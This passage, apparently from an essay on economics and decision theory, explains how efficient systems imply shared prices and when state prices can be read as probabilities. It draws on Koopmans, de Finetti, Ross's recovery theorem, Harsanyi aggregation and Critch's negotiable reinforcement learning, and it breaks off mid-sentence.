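Koopmans also gives a test for any proposed set of prices. When an outside economy offers to exchange goods with the system at those prices, the system's allocation remains efficient if and only if the proposed prices are among the allocation's implied prices. If outsiders would swap enzyme for slime one for one, the colony at its equal-price allocation could not gain by trading. If they offered two units of slime for one of enzyme, the colony could switch to the last allocation in the table and sell 0.41 units of enzyme. It would then have 2.24 units of enzyme, as before, and its slime would rise to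 2.48 units.

### Increasing returns

Equal trade-off rates guarantee efficiency only if marginal returns are diminishing or constant. Suppose each part of the colony now produces *e*² of enzyme and (1 − *e*)² of slime, so returns increase with effort. If both parts split their effort evenly, both have a trade-off rate of 1, and the colony gets 0.5 of each good. If one part makes only enzyme and the other only slime, the colony gets 1 of each. A commenter on Wentworth's post pointed out this condition, and Wentworth agreed.

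An efficient allocation can also lack a common price in the full sense, meaning prices at which each part's output is the most valuable it could produce. Suppose one part makes only enzyme while the other splits its effort evenly, for a total of 1.25 of enzyme and 0.25 of slime. No other allocation dominates this one. But the part that splits its effort makes only 0.25 of each good, and at any prices it could produce more value by making only the higher-priced good.

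In Wald's problem, randomising filled in the gaps that make a set non-convex, and alternating between outputs can do the same here. A part that put all its effort into enzyme half the time and into slime the other half would average 0.5 of each, twice what it gets from an even split. A system that can't alternate, perhaps because switching uses too many resources, may be efficient without behaving as if its parts had shared trade-off rates.

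### Efficiency within every pair

Many systems adjust only a few parts at a time. Goldman and Starr (1982), in *Pairwise, t-Wise, and Pareto Optimalities*, show that such a system can run out of improvements before it is efficient. Their example has three traders and three goods. With names added, it looks like this:

| Trader | Holdings | Value of a unit of apples | Value of a unit of bread | Value of a unit of cheese |
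|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 apples, 1 bread | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 bread, 1 cheese | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Cal | 1 apples, 1 cheese | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Ben would like Ana's bread, but the only other good he can offer is cheese, which is worthless to her. For the same reason, neither of the other two pairs can make a trade that benefits both people. But if Ana gives Ben a little bread, Ben gives Cal the same amount of cheese, and Cal gives Ana the same amount of apples, all three gain.

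No set of prices fits these holdings. Ana keeps both apples and bread, so apples must cost twice as much as bread. Ben's holdings require bread to cost twice as much as cheese, and Cal's require cheese to cost twice as much as apples. Together, these requirements would make apples cost eight times their own price. But any two of them are compatible. For example, prices of 4, 2 and 1 for apples, bread and cheese meet Ana's and Ben's requirements.

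This cannot happen with only two goods, because there is a single relative price and each trader's requirement is a range of values for it. If every two of these ranges overlap, they all have a value in common. With three goods there are two relative prices and each trader's requirement is a line in a plane, and three lines can cross in pairs without all meeting at one point.

Common prices return if the traders' holdings overlap enough. Suppose all three also had coins, each worth 1 to everyone. Ben could then buy bread from Ana at 1.5 coins a unit, and both would gain. Goldman and Starr credit Allan Feldman with the theorem that if everyone holds and values the same good, an allocation that is efficient within every pair is efficient overall. Trout Rader proved that the same is true if one trader holds some of every good and can act as an intermediary.

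Goldman and Starr extend both results to larger groups. If no group of *t* traders can improve on its holdings, the whole allocation is efficient when one trader holds all but *t* − 2 of the goods, or when all but *t* − 2 of the traders hold the same good. They leave open exactly which patterns of holdings are sufficient. An observer who finds every pair of organs in balance therefore can't conclude that the body has a single set of prices without also checking whether the organs use a common resource, such as energy.

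### Markets without trade

Wentworth calls any set of subsystems a "market" if it is Pareto-efficient with respect to several goals, and calls the subsystems' shared trade-off rates "prices". Stock traders are one example, but the definition doesn't require any trading.

His most striking example is temperature. Two bodies in contact can exchange energy, and each has some entropy, a measure of how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with its overall condition. A body's temperature is the amount of energy it gains or loses per unit change in its entropy. When a joule of energy leaves a body at 400 kelvin, that body's entropy therefore falls by 1/400 of a joule per kelvin. When the joule enters a body at 300 kelvin, the second body's entropy rises by 1/300. Total entropy increases, and energy keeps flowing until the temperatures are equal.

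One commenter objected that the hot body gets nothing for the energy it gives up, so the two bodies are not agents pursuing their own goals. This is true, but Wentworth's definition doesn't require such agents. Total entropy is at its maximum for the available energy, which is enough to produce a common multiplier. The objection matters more for anyone who hopes to infer beliefs from prices, because even two rocks that have lain against each other long enough to reach the same temperature form a market in Wentworth's sense.

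Another commenter, who has written about exchange in biology, argued that a market also needs reliable, voluntary exchange, which in nature has to be enforced somehow. A fruit, for instance, encloses its seeds in sugar, so an animal can hardly eat the sugar without carrying the seeds. Wentworth replied that voluntary exchange is only one process that can lead to efficiency. Asked whether an efficient central plan would also count as a market, he said it would behave like one, since the planner would have at least implicit prices.

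Koopmans had reached the same mathematical conclusion in 1951. He derived prices from the available technology and the requirement of efficiency, without assuming a market or separate owners. One of his examples was the routing of empty railway wagons, which had no market prices at different locations. Kantorovich recommended such prices to Soviet planners under the name "objectively determined valuations".

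The common-price theorem does not show whether a real system will reach an efficient allocation. Koopmans proved that an efficient allocation, once reached, will persist if managers expand profitable activities and contract unprofitable ones, but he did not claim that these rules would make an inefficient economy efficient. A commenter on Wentworth's post cited a theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite as a reason to doubt that real markets reach efficiency. The theorem shows that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and it is uncertain whether they could both gain from trading, no voluntary arrangement without an outside subsidy can guarantee every worthwhile trade. Makowski and Ostroy (1992), in *General Equilibrium and Market Socialism*, distinguish the information that prices provide from the incentives they create. The common-price theorem does not address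 how subsystems learn the prices or why they would act on them.

Even in an efficient system, shared prices don't determine how the system as a whole will respond to a large offer. Nate Soares illustrates this in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* with an example about peppers and mushrooms. His figures contain an error in a derivative, but a corrected version supports the same point. Let Alice's utility be 2 ln *p* + ln *m*, where *p* and *m* are her peppers and mushrooms, and let Bob's be ln *p* + 2 ln *m*. If Alice has 120 peppers and 20 mushrooms, and Bob has 30 peppers and 20 mushrooms, a mushroom is worth 3 peppers to each of them. If an outsider then offers 60 peppers for 10 mushrooms, Alice would accept and Bob would refuse. So if one of them owns nearly everything, the market's response depends on which one it is, although the price is 3 peppers either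 way.

The dialogue also considers whether such a market is itself an agent. Suppose outsiders offer one deal in which Alice loses 1 pepper and Bob gains 2 mushrooms, and another in which Alice gains 3 peppers and Bob loses 2 mushrooms. Whoever loses from a deal would refuse it on its own, even though accepting both would leave Alice with 2 more peppers and Bob with as many mushrooms as before. Soares argues that sufficiently capable participants would accept both deals and share the gain. Wentworth's character replies that a pancreas and a thalamus will not start making side deals in energy, so the subsystems of an organism may have the same prices without forming an agent.

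### States, goods and persons

The common-price theorem and Wald's theorem use the same hyperplane, with different things as the coordinates.

| | Wald's theorem | Production | Welfare economics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each coordinate measures | expected payoff in one state | total amount of one good | utility of one person |
| The normal vector gives | an implied prior | implied prices | welfare weights |
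| A weight of zero means | a state with no probability | a good with no value at the margin | a person who does not count |
| Convexity can come from | randomised rules | constant or diminishing returns | lotteries over outcomes |

The histories overlap as well. According to Ross Starr's biographical article *Arrow, Kenneth Joseph (born 1921)*, the economist Kenneth Arrow studied with Wald at Columbia and learned the importance of separating hyperplanes at the RAND Corporation in 1948. In 1949 he published a paper with David Blackwell and Meyer Girshick on Bayes and minimax solutions. At a seminar on welfare economics, he noticed that the speaker was using calculus but drawing separating hyperplanes. In 1951 he published proofs of the welfare theorems that used convex sets instead of calculus and also covered corner solutions. One of these theorems states that, if technology and preferences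 are convex, prices and a suitable redistribution of wealth can sustain any Pareto-efficient allocation as a competitive equilibrium, with an exception for some low-income households.

Wald's problem also has subsystems, one for each observation, because a rule's payoff vector is the sum of what its responses to the different observations contribute. *Generalized Efficient Solutions for Sums of Sets* builds on an algorithm that uses this fact to find admissible rules. For the cell from the earlier sections, making the enzyme after a positive signal contributes (4.8, −0.4), making it after a negative signal contributes (1.2, −1.6), and doing nothing after either signal contributes (0, 0).

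We can treat the two responses as subsystems that produce payoffs in two states. When the cell follows its signal, each response sets one of the limits found earlier. The response to a positive signal requires a prior of at least 1/13, and the response to a negative signal requires a prior of at most 4/7. These ranges overlap, so the rule is efficient. When the cell reverses its signal, one response requires a prior of at most 1/13 and the other a prior of at least 4/7. No prior meets both requirements, so the cell could do better in both states.

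Although the mathematics is the same, not every set of prices can be read as a set of probabilities. We could rescale the colony's equal prices to 50% for enzyme and 50% for slime, but these percentages are not the chances of anything. They also depend on the units we choose. If we measured slime in units half as large, each unit would have half the price, and the percentages would become 67% and 33%, although the colony had not changed. Implied priors also depend on units, but an observer can measure the payoffs in every state in one unit, such as offspring. Enzyme and slime are different goods, and the theorem provides no common unit for them apart from the prices.

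The normal vector also does not determine its own interpretation. Che and colleagues show that when the coordinates are people's utilities, one can interpret the weights as a social planner's priorities or as the people's bargaining power. The same efficient outcome fits both interpretations, and it may have arisen without a planner or any bargaining. A price comes closer to expressing a belief when the goods are deliveries that depend on the state of the world, such as sugar tomorrow if the pond dries up.

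## When implied prices are probabilities

### State prices

Suppose a bacterial colony shares out two goods, a unit of sugar that arrives tomorrow only if the pond dries up and a unit that arrives tomorrow only if it stays wet. The implied price of each good today is called a state price. If the state prices are 0.57 for the dry state and 0.38 for the wet one, a unit of sugar that arrives in either case has an implied price of 0.95 units of sugar today. Dividing each state price by this total gives 0.6 and 0.4.

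Normalised in this way, state prices obey the axioms of probability. None is negative, because extra sugar never hurts, and they add up to 1. A contract that delivers sugar if either of two incompatible events occurs is equivalent to holding a separate contract for each event, so its price is the sum of their prices. Economists call these normalised prices risk-neutral probabilities. A risk-neutral agent cares only about the expected amount of sugar, so it would find every price fair if these were its probabilities.

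Enzyme and slime had no common unit, but sugar in one state and sugar in another do. The implied prices still depend on which unit we choose, as they did for the bettor whose winnings could be counted in dollars or euros. We therefore cannot conclude from the axioms alone that these prices are anyone's beliefs about the pond.

### Ruling out a sure loss

*Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium* (Nau and McCardle, 1991) traces the link between prices and probabilities to Bruno de Finetti. In 1937 he proposed measuring a person's probability for an event by the price at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event occurs. Suppose someone's price is $0.60 for rain and $0.50 for no rain. An opponent can sell them both tickets for $1.10 and pay out exactly $1 whatever the weather, making a certain profit of $0.10. A set of trades that guarantees a profit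 is called an arbitrage, and de Finetti showed that prices rule it out exactly when they obey the laws of probability.

Nau and McCardle's version doesn't require a single price for buying and selling. They define a gamble as a list of gains and losses, one for each state, and call it acceptable if the person would take it at a small enough scale. They also assume that combinations of acceptable gambles are acceptable. Then no such combination loses money in every state if and only if some probability distribution gives every acceptable gamble an expected value of at least zero.

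If such a distribution exists, every combination also has an expected value of at least zero, so none can lose in every state. Conversely, if no combination loses in every state, a hyperplane separates the combinations from the gambles that do, and its rescaled normal vector is the distribution, as in the proof of Wald's theorem.

The same result underlies much of the theory of asset prices. In one of Nau and McCardle's examples, a share costs $20 and will be worth $36 in a good state or $12 in a bad one, and money can be borrowed or lent at 8% interest. If π is the normalised price of the good state, ruling out arbitrage requires

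20 = [36π + 12(1 − π)] / 1.08,

so π = 0.4. Anyone who sold an asset that depends on the same two states at a price that did not fit this number would give others a sure profit. Yet an investor in the example thinks that the good state has a probability of 50%.

Nau and McCardle observe that welfare economists call the no-arbitrage condition Pareto optimality. To see why, suppose the colony has one unit of sugar in each state, and its two parts, A and B, each hold half a unit in both states. Both have logarithmic utility, but A gives the dry state a probability of 0.8 and B gives it 0.4. At the margin, A would give up nearly 4 units of wet-state sugar for one more unit of dry-state sugar, while B would part with a unit of dry-state sugar for about 0.67 units of wet-state sugar. A middleman could buy 0.01 units of dry-state sugar from B for 0.007 units of wet-state sugar, sell it to A for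 0.03, and keep 0.023. Both parts would still be better off by their own standards. If no middleman could make such a profit, no rearrangement would help one part without hurting the other.

If a system's allocation is efficient, an observer can use the common-price theorem to assign it state prices, even if the system has no middleman and its parts don't trade.

### Probability times marginal utility

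To see what these prices measure, suppose that a subsystem gives state *s* the probability *p*ₛ and gets utility *u*(*x*ₛ) from holding *x*ₛ units there. A small extra amount in state *s* raises its expected utility at the rate *p*ₛ*u*′(*x*ₛ), where *u*′ is marginal utility, the gain from one more unit. Its trade-off rate between two states is the ratio of these products. If it holds some of the good in every state, efficiency makes this ratio equal to the ratio of the state prices, so

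*q*ₛ = *p*ₛ*u*′(*x*ₛ) / [*p*₁*u*′(*x*₁) + … + *p*ₖ*u*′(*x*ₖ)],

where *q*ₛ is the normalised price of state *s* and *k* is the number of states. A state can be expensive because it is likely or because an extra unit would be especially useful there.

An investor who thinks the good state has a 50% chance can therefore accept a price of 40%. With the utility function in Nau and McCardle's example, they buy 3.38 shares with borrowed money, which leaves them about $81 richer in the good state than in the bad one. An extra dollar is then worth two thirds as much to them in the good state as in the bad one. Multiplying each state's probability by the relative value of a dollar there gives a ratio of 0.5 × 2 to 0.5 × 3, or 40 to 60. This matches the 40% price, so they have no reason to buy more.

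Efficient sharing equalises the products across subsystems, but the subsystems' probabilities can still differ. Suppose the colony's two parts start with equal wealth, as they do when each holds half a unit of sugar in each state, and trade until no gains are left. With logarithmic utility, a part spends a share of its wealth on each state equal to the probability it gives that state. If prices are normalised so that the colony's sugar is worth 1 in total, each part has 0.5 to spend. A spends 0.4 on the dry state and B spends 0.2, so the price of the single dry-state unit is 0.6.

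| | Pond dries up | Pond stays wet |
|---|---|---|
| A's probability | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B's probability | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| A's sugar | 0.667 | 0.25 |
| B's sugar | 0.333 | 0.75 |
| Normalised state price | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Marginal utility here is 1 divided by the amount held. For A, the products of probability and marginal utility are 0.8/0.667 = 1.2 in the dry state and 0.2/0.25 = 0.8 in the other. For B, they are 0.4/0.333 = 1.2 and 0.6/0.75 = 0.8. Both parts therefore have the same implied price for the dry state, 1.2/(1.2 + 0.8) = 0.6, although neither believes its probability is 0.6. The price also depends on how wealth is divided, and would be 0.7 if A had three quarters of it.

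De Finetti held that probability has no meaning beyond a person's prices. On that view, both parts give the dry state a probability of 0.6 after they trade, because both would buy or sell a little more at that price. But the same test would have given 0.8 and 0.4 before they traded, so their "beliefs" would have changed although neither had learned anything about the pond. The definition works for predicting which small bets a part will accept next, but it seems wrong as an account of what the part believes about the world.

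Nau and McCardle are less troubled by this. They report that Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler, who had pointed out the effect, called it "startling and unreasonable" that a market should force everyone's apparent probabilities to agree. Nau and McCardle reply that economists can describe rational behaviour without separating beliefs from preferences. They compare a normalised state price to the reciprocal of a temperature, which physicists can measure although they cannot measure entropy directly. The reply is fair if the aim is to explain trade, but someone who wants to ascribe beliefs needs to separate them from preferences.

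An observer who knows a part's utility function and holdings can calculate its probabilities from the prices. Under logarithmic utility, A's probabilities are in the ratio 0.6 × 0.667 to 0.4 × 0.25, or 4 to 1, which recovers A's probability of 0.8. If the observer wrongly took the utility function to be −1/*x*, they would calculate A's probability as 0.91 and B's as 0.23 from the same prices and holdings.

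### When prices reveal beliefs

The formula gives *q* = *p* when marginal utility is the same in every state. This is true, for example, of a risk-neutral part, whose marginal utility is constant. The part must also hold some of the good in every state. If A and B were both risk-neutral, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.4, an efficient allocation could give A all the dry-state sugar and B all the wet-state sugar. Any price from 0.4 to 0.8 would be consistent with that allocation. If A also held some of the wet-state sugar, the price would have to be 0.8, A's probability.

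A risk-averse part's marginal utility is also constant if it is fully insured, meaning that it holds the same amount in every state. All the parts can be fully insured only if the total is the same in every state, which economists call no aggregate uncertainty. If the risk-averse parts also agree on the probabilities, every efficient allocation insures them fully. If any part's holdings varied, giving each part its average holding under the shared probabilities would use the same total, make every part whose holdings had varied better off, and leave no part worse off. So if both parts of the colony gave the dry state a probability of 0.6, they would each hold half a unit in both states, and the price of 0.6 would be a belief they share.

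Even if the parts agree on the probabilities, the implied prices can differ from them when the total amount of sugar varies between states. Suppose both parts give the dry state a probability of 0.6, but two units of sugar are available if the pond dries up and one if it doesn't. The products are then in the ratio 0.6/2 to 0.4/1, and the price of the dry state falls to 0.43 because sugar is more plentiful in that state.

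Even full insurance does not remove the problem of state-dependent stakes, because the same amount of sugar may be more useful in one state than in the other.

Strzalecki and Werner (2011), in *Efficient Allocations under Ambiguity*, show how much of the result still holds when the total varies. They group states with the same total. Under expected utility and risk aversion, if the parts agree on the relative probabilities within every group, each part's efficient holdings are the same across the states in a group, even if the parts disagree about how probable the groups are. The ratios of prices within a group then equal the ratios of probabilities. Suppose the pond can dry up and leave salt, dry up without leaving salt, or stay wet, with one unit of sugar if it dries up and two if it stays wet. If both parts have logarithmic utility and give these states probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6,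 the normalised prices are about 0.43, 0.14 and 0.43. These differ from the probabilities, but the first price is three times the second, which matches the ratio of their probabilities.

### Parts with sets of priors

A part may have a range of priors rather than a single one and, like the trader who stayed out of the market, judge each option by its worst case across that range. If its holdings are constant, it accepts a small bet only when the bet is favourable under every prior in the range. Its indifference curve therefore has a kink at constant holdings, and it would keep those holdings at prices equal to any prior in the range.

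*Risk Sharing in the Small and in the Large* (Ghirardato and Siniscalchi, 2018) describes a result that Antoine Billot and three co-authors proved for such agents in 2000. With no aggregate uncertainty, risk-averse agents of this kind bet with each other if and only if their sets of priors have no member in common. For example, suppose A's probabilities for the dry state run from 0.5 to 0.8 and B's from 0.3 to 0.6. Any price from 0.5 to 0.6 is in both ranges, so full insurance is efficient. If A's range were 0.7 to 0.8 instead, A would buy dry-state sugar from B at a price of 0.65, since each would expect to gain under every probability in its range.

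Rigotti, Shannon and Strzalecki (2008), in *Subjective Beliefs and ex ante Trade*, generalise this by defining beliefs through prices. As Strzalecki and Werner state the definition, a probability distribution is a subjective belief at some holdings if every alternative the agent likes at least as much as those holdings has at least as high an expected amount under that distribution. Geometrically, the distribution is normal to a hyperplane supporting the set of these alternatives. At constant holdings, the definition gives the usual answer for several theories of choice. An expected-utility maximiser with a smooth utility function has one belief, its prior, and a worst-case chooser has its whole set of priors. An agent that averages over several candidate distributions, with some aversion to not knowing which is right, has the average distribution as its belief.

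With this definition, Rigotti and colleagues show that when there is no aggregate uncertainty, full insurance is efficient if and only if the agents share some belief. The theorem covers a broad class of preferences that favour smoothing consumption across states. However, the term "belief" can mislead when an agent's holdings differ across states. After A and B trade, the definition assigns both a probability of 0.6 for the dry state, which is again the price. Ghirardato and Siniscalchi prefer the term "supporting probabilities".

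Ghirardato and Siniscalchi also show that agents need not always prefer more even holdings. In one of their examples, an agent whose holdings are already uneven would prefer to make them more uneven, yet every efficient allocation still fully insures everyone. Roughly, each agent must prefer a constant amount to any varying holdings with the same expected amount under its supporting probabilities. An observer can therefore apply the result to some systems that seek risk in part of their range.

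Sets of priors can also make a system appear to have more precise beliefs than its parts do. If A's probabilities range from 0.5 to 0.8 and B's from 0.3 to 0.5, the only price at which both stay fully insured is 0.5. Nau and McCardle describe the same effect in markets where people's buying and selling prices differ. The prices that fit everyone are the ones that fall within every person's range, and there may be only one such price even if each person's opinions are vague.

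### Probabilities from option prices

People most often read probabilities off prices in financial markets. A put option on a stock index pays the amount by which the index ends below a chosen level, the strike. Suppose the index stands at 1, and someone buys 100 puts with a strike of 0.80 and sells 100 with a strike of 0.79. The package pays 1 if the index ends at 0.79 or lower and nothing if it ends at 0.80 or higher, so it is close to a bet that pays 1 if the index falls by a fifth or more. If the two puts cost 0.0030 and 0.0026, the package costs 0.04, and adjusting for interest gives a risk-neutral probability of about 4%.

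As the strikes get closer together, this calculation becomes the formula in *Forecasting Crashes with a Smile* (Martin and Shi, 2025), which multiplies the slope of put prices at the strike by the return on a safe asset. Repeating the calculation at every strike gives a whole distribution. Economists do the same with contracts that pay out when inflation passes a given level. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) warns that such a market-implied distribution is not a subjective belief, and suggests comparing it with surveys to learn how investors adjust for risk.

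The adjustment is large for crashes because total wealth falls, leaving most investors poorer, so they value an extra dollar more. Martin and Shi find that risk-neutral probabilities forecast crashes quite well but overstate their likelihood, especially in frightening times. An observer who treated the prices as beliefs would conclude that investors expect far more crashes than occur.

One can correct for this by assuming a utility function. *The Physical Crash Frontier* (Zhuang, 2026) uses an investor whose wealth is all in the index and whose marginal utility is proportional to 1/*x*² when the index is at *x*. Multiplying each risk-neutral probability by *x*² and rescaling the results so they sum to 1 gives this investor's probabilities. Suppose the risk-neutral distribution gives a 10% chance that the index ends at 0.8 and a 90% chance that it ends at about 1.02. The investor's probability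 of the fall is then 0.064/1.004, or about 6.4%.

In practice, options trade at a limited number of strikes with a gap between buying and selling prices. Zhuang takes more than a thousand weekly sets of S&P 500 option quotes from 2013 to 2023 and works out every distribution that fits them. Even with all the quotes, the highest crash probability that fits is two to three times the lowest.

These ranges also depend on Zhuang's limit on how high the index can go. Without it, and under some technical conditions, the quotes are consistent with probabilities arbitrarily close to zero. For example, a one-in-a-trillion chance that the index rises a hundred-million-fold adds at most 0.0001 to the price of a call option, which pays if the index ends above its strike. But it adds 10,000 to the total used for rescaling, which cuts the 6.4% to less than a thousandth of one per cent. So even after assuming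 a utility function, the observer needs grounds other than the quotes to rule out absurdly large gains.

### Ross's recovery theorem

Ross (2015), in *The Recovery Theorem*, tries to separate beliefs from attitudes to risk without assuming a utility function. He uses the state prices that would hold in each possible current state, as well as those that hold now. His main assumption is that the price in state *i* of a unit delivered next period in state *j* is

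*p*ᵢⱼ = δ *f*ᵢⱼ *h*ⱼ/*h*ᵢ.

Here *f*ᵢⱼ is the probability of moving from state *i* to state *j*, *h* is marginal utility, which depends only on the state, and δ is the one-period discount factor.

Suppose that the pond's seasons are dry or wet, and that the state prices are as follows.

| Current season | Price of a unit if the next season is dry | Price of a unit if the next season is wet |
|---|---|---|
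| Dry | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Wet | 0.225 | 0.72 |

There are four prices and four unknowns, namely two probabilities, the ratio of the marginal utilities, and δ. Let *c*ᵢ = 1/*h*ᵢ. Multiplying the equation by *c*ⱼ and adding up over the next states gives

*p*ᵢ₁*c*₁ + … + *p*ᵢₖ*c*ₖ = δ*c*ᵢ,

because the probabilities of the next states add up to 1. In the language of linear algebra, *c* is an eigenvector of the table of prices. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, a table of non-negative prices has only one eigenvector with all positive entries, apart from rescaling, as long as every state can eventually lead to every other.

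In the example it is (4, 5), with δ = 0.9. The first row gives 0.45 × 4 + 0.36 × 5 = 3.6, which is 0.9 × 4, and the second gives 4.5, which is 0.9 × 5. The probability that a dry season follows a wet one is then 0.225 × 4 / (0.9 × 5) = 20%, while the normalised price is 24%. The probability that a dry season follows a dry one is 50%, while the normalised price is 56%. These prices would arise if the colony had logarithmic utility and consumed 4 units of sugar in every dry season and 5 in every wet one.

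As an illustration, Ross applied the method to S&P 500 options on a single day in April 2011. The recovered probability that the index would fall by more than 32% in six months was 1.2%, compared with 0.08% in simulations based on returns since 1960. Options give prices only from the current state, so he had to estimate the rest of the table from options with different maturities. With quarterly data, the estimated discount factor was slightly above 1, which would mean that investors prefer to wait. He took this as a warning about how sensitive the estimates are. *Generalized Recovery* (2015) drops the assumption that the probabilities of moving between states stay the same over time. Its method can recover these probabilities when prices are available for more maturities than there are states, or for more maturities than there are unknown parameters in marginal utility.

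Borovička, Hansen and Scheinkman (2016), in *Misspecified Recovery*, object to the assumption that marginal utility depends only on the current state, which fails if shocks have permanent effects. Suppose that each season is dry with probability 25%, whatever came before, and that a dry season permanently lowers consumption by 20% while a wet one permanently raises it by 20%. With logarithmic utility and a discount factor of 0.96, a unit in the next season costs 0.96 × 0.25/0.8 = 0.3 if the season is dry and 0.96 × 0.75/1.2 = 0.6 if it is wet. Both rows of the table are (0.3, 0.6), so the positive eigenvector is (1, 1), and Ross's method gives a dry season a probability of one third, which is just the normalised price.

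Ross had proved that his method always returns the normalised prices when the interest rate is the same in every state, as it is here. He conceded that the result may seem strange and attributed it to the model's finite set of recurring states. He also showed that in a model with random growth, state prices alone don't determine the expected rate of growth.

Borovička and colleagues show that the problem is general. Marginal utility can include an extra factor, a "martingale component", whose expected value under the investors' beliefs is always 1. In the pond example, it is 4/3 after a dry season and 8/9 after a wet one. Ross's method multiplies the true probabilities by this factor, so the recovered beliefs include part of the adjustment for long-term risk. State prices contain no information about the size of the factor, and many standard models of asset prices imply that it is substantial.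 The recovered 1.2% chance of a crash may therefore still include some of the premium investors pay for protection.

An analyst needs evidence other than prices to separate the two. Some economists compare option prices with the history of returns. They can infer beliefs from this comparison only if investors expect crashes about as often as crashes have happened, but Zhuang cites surveys in which people put the probability of a crash far above its historical frequency.

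## Systems whose parts disagree

An efficient system has common state prices even if its parts disagree about the world. The colony whose two parts gave a dry pond probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 had a single price of 0.6. An observer may also be able to describe the whole colony as one agent, with one probability distribution and one utility function, but this depends mainly on whether the parts share their beliefs.

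### Harsanyi's theorem

The case of shared beliefs goes back to Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. As Mongin (1994) states the theorem, the members of a group and a planner who chooses for them all rank lotteries by expected utility. The planner also satisfies Pareto indifference, which means being indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. The planner's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, plus a constant:

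u₀ = a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ + b.

Under Pareto indifference, the planner's expected utility for a lottery depends only on the list of the members' expected utilities. Tossing a fair coin to choose between two lotteries averages both the two lists and the planner's two expected utilities. A function that preserves averages in this way is a weighted sum plus a constant, so the planner's expected utility is a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, plus a constant. Some weights could still be negative, since a planner who wanted to harm a member would satisfy Pareto indifference. To rule this out, one can require the planner to prefer one lottery to another whenever some member does and no member has the opposite preference.

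Harsanyi assumed that the planner maximises expected utility. *Complete Class* derives a similar result from efficiency alone. It applies the hyperplane argument to people instead of states, and shows that an efficient choice maximises a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities. If the members share a probability distribution, this sum is the expected value of a single utility function under that distribution. An observer can then describe the group as one agent with the members' beliefs and a mixture of their goals.

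### Why one prior no longer fits

Suppose the colony gives its two parts equal weight. It then maximises

Suppose a system has two parts, A and B, that disagree about the weather. A gives dry weather a probability of 0.8 and wet weather 0.2, while B gives them 0.4 and 0.6. If the two parts' expected utilities are weighted equally, the weighted sum for an option is 0.5 × [0.8 × (A's utility if dry) + 0.2 × (A's utility if wet)] + 0.5 × [0.4 × (B's utility if dry) + 0.6 × (B's utility if wet)].

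A gain for A counts four times as much in the dry state as in the wet one, while a gain for B counts two thirds as much. A single agent with one prior, and a utility function that is the same in both states, would apply the same ratio to both parts, and no prior gives odds of both 4 to 1 and 2 to 3.

The argument extends to any group. Suppose that the group has a prior p₀ and a utility function u₀, and measure everyone's utility from the same baseline outcome. Harsanyi's reasoning then requires

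p₀(*s*)u₀(*x*) = a₁p₁(*s*)u₁(*x*) + … + aₙpₙ(*s*)uₙ(*x*)

for every state *s* and outcome *x*. Moving from one state to another multiplies the left side by the same number whatever the outcome, so it must do the same to the right side. If no member's utility function is a weighted sum of the others', this happens only when all the members with non-zero weights give the two states the same odds. Members who disagree can't all count.

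Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, proved an early impossibility result about general procedures for combining opinions. They assumed that the group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs and its values only on their values, that the group adopts any belief the members all share, and that its choices are always Pareto-efficient. Any procedure that meets these conditions takes the group's beliefs from a single member.

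*Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (Mongin 1995) uses Savage's axioms to reach a similar conclusion for a single group with fixed opinions. If the planner has to respect only weak forms of unanimity, some form of dictatorship follows. If, whenever some members have a preference and nobody objects, the planner must also share that preference, no solution exists unless the members have the same probabilities or the same utilities. These results depend on technical independence assumptions like the one in the argument above. When those assumptions fail, compromises can exist. For example, if A and B had the same utility function and disagreed only about the pond, a group prior of 0.6 would respect all their unanimous preferences.

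Letting the group's utility depend on the state also avoids the impossibility. The colony then has a prior of 50% and a utility function that gives A and B weights of 0.8 and 0.4 if the pond is dry, and 0.2 and 0.6 if it is wet. But as with a single agent, an observer could ascribe any other full-support prior to the colony. In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, Mongin finds that this trade-off holds in general. Adding hypothetical preferences to determine the probabilities, as Schmeidler, Karni and Vind did, brings back versions of the impossibility, though under stronger technical assumptions.

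### Averaging the beliefs

A group can have a single compromise prior if it sometimes overrides its members' unanimous wishes. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) illustrates this with two gentlemen considering a duel. For both, winning has a utility of 1 and not fighting has a utility of 0. Losing has a utility of −5 for the first and 0 for the second. Their probabilities are as follows.

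| | First man is stronger | Second man is stronger | Second man is better armed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First man's probabilities | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Second man's probabilities | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Arithmetic average | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Geometric average, rescaled | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.37 |

Two men are considering a duel, which the first man wins only if he is stronger. Each thinks he has an 85% chance of winning, so both want to fight. Averaging their utilities gives the pair 0.5 if the first man wins and −2 if the second does. If their probabilities are also averaged arithmetically, fighting has an expected utility of −0.75, so the group would call off a duel that both men want.

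Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler showed in 2004 that arithmetic averaging is the right method if the group has to follow a unanimous preference only when its members agree on every probability relevant to the choice. Dietrich objects that such a group doesn't learn as a Bayesian would. Suppose both men learn that the second is not better armed. If the group updates its averaged probabilities, the first man has an 83% chance of winning and the duel is worth fighting. If the men update first and the group then averages their probabilities, his chance is 72% and the duel isn't worth fighting. Geometric averaging gives 80% in either order. Dietrich proves that, except in problems with exactly two states, geometric averaging is the only continuous method that always agrees with Bayes' rule and respects unanimity among members with identical beliefs. Utilities still combine as a weighted sum.

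### Weights that follow the evidence

The other option is to keep Pareto efficiency and give up the single prior. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two parties who will jointly own a machine. They must agree in advance on a policy, which specifies the machine's action after every possible history of observations and actions. They know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Critch counts a policy as efficient if no other policy is better for both parties, each judging by their own beliefs.

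The theorem states that a policy is efficient exactly when there are non-negative weights w₁ and w₂, adding up to 1, such that after every history *h* the machine's choice maximises

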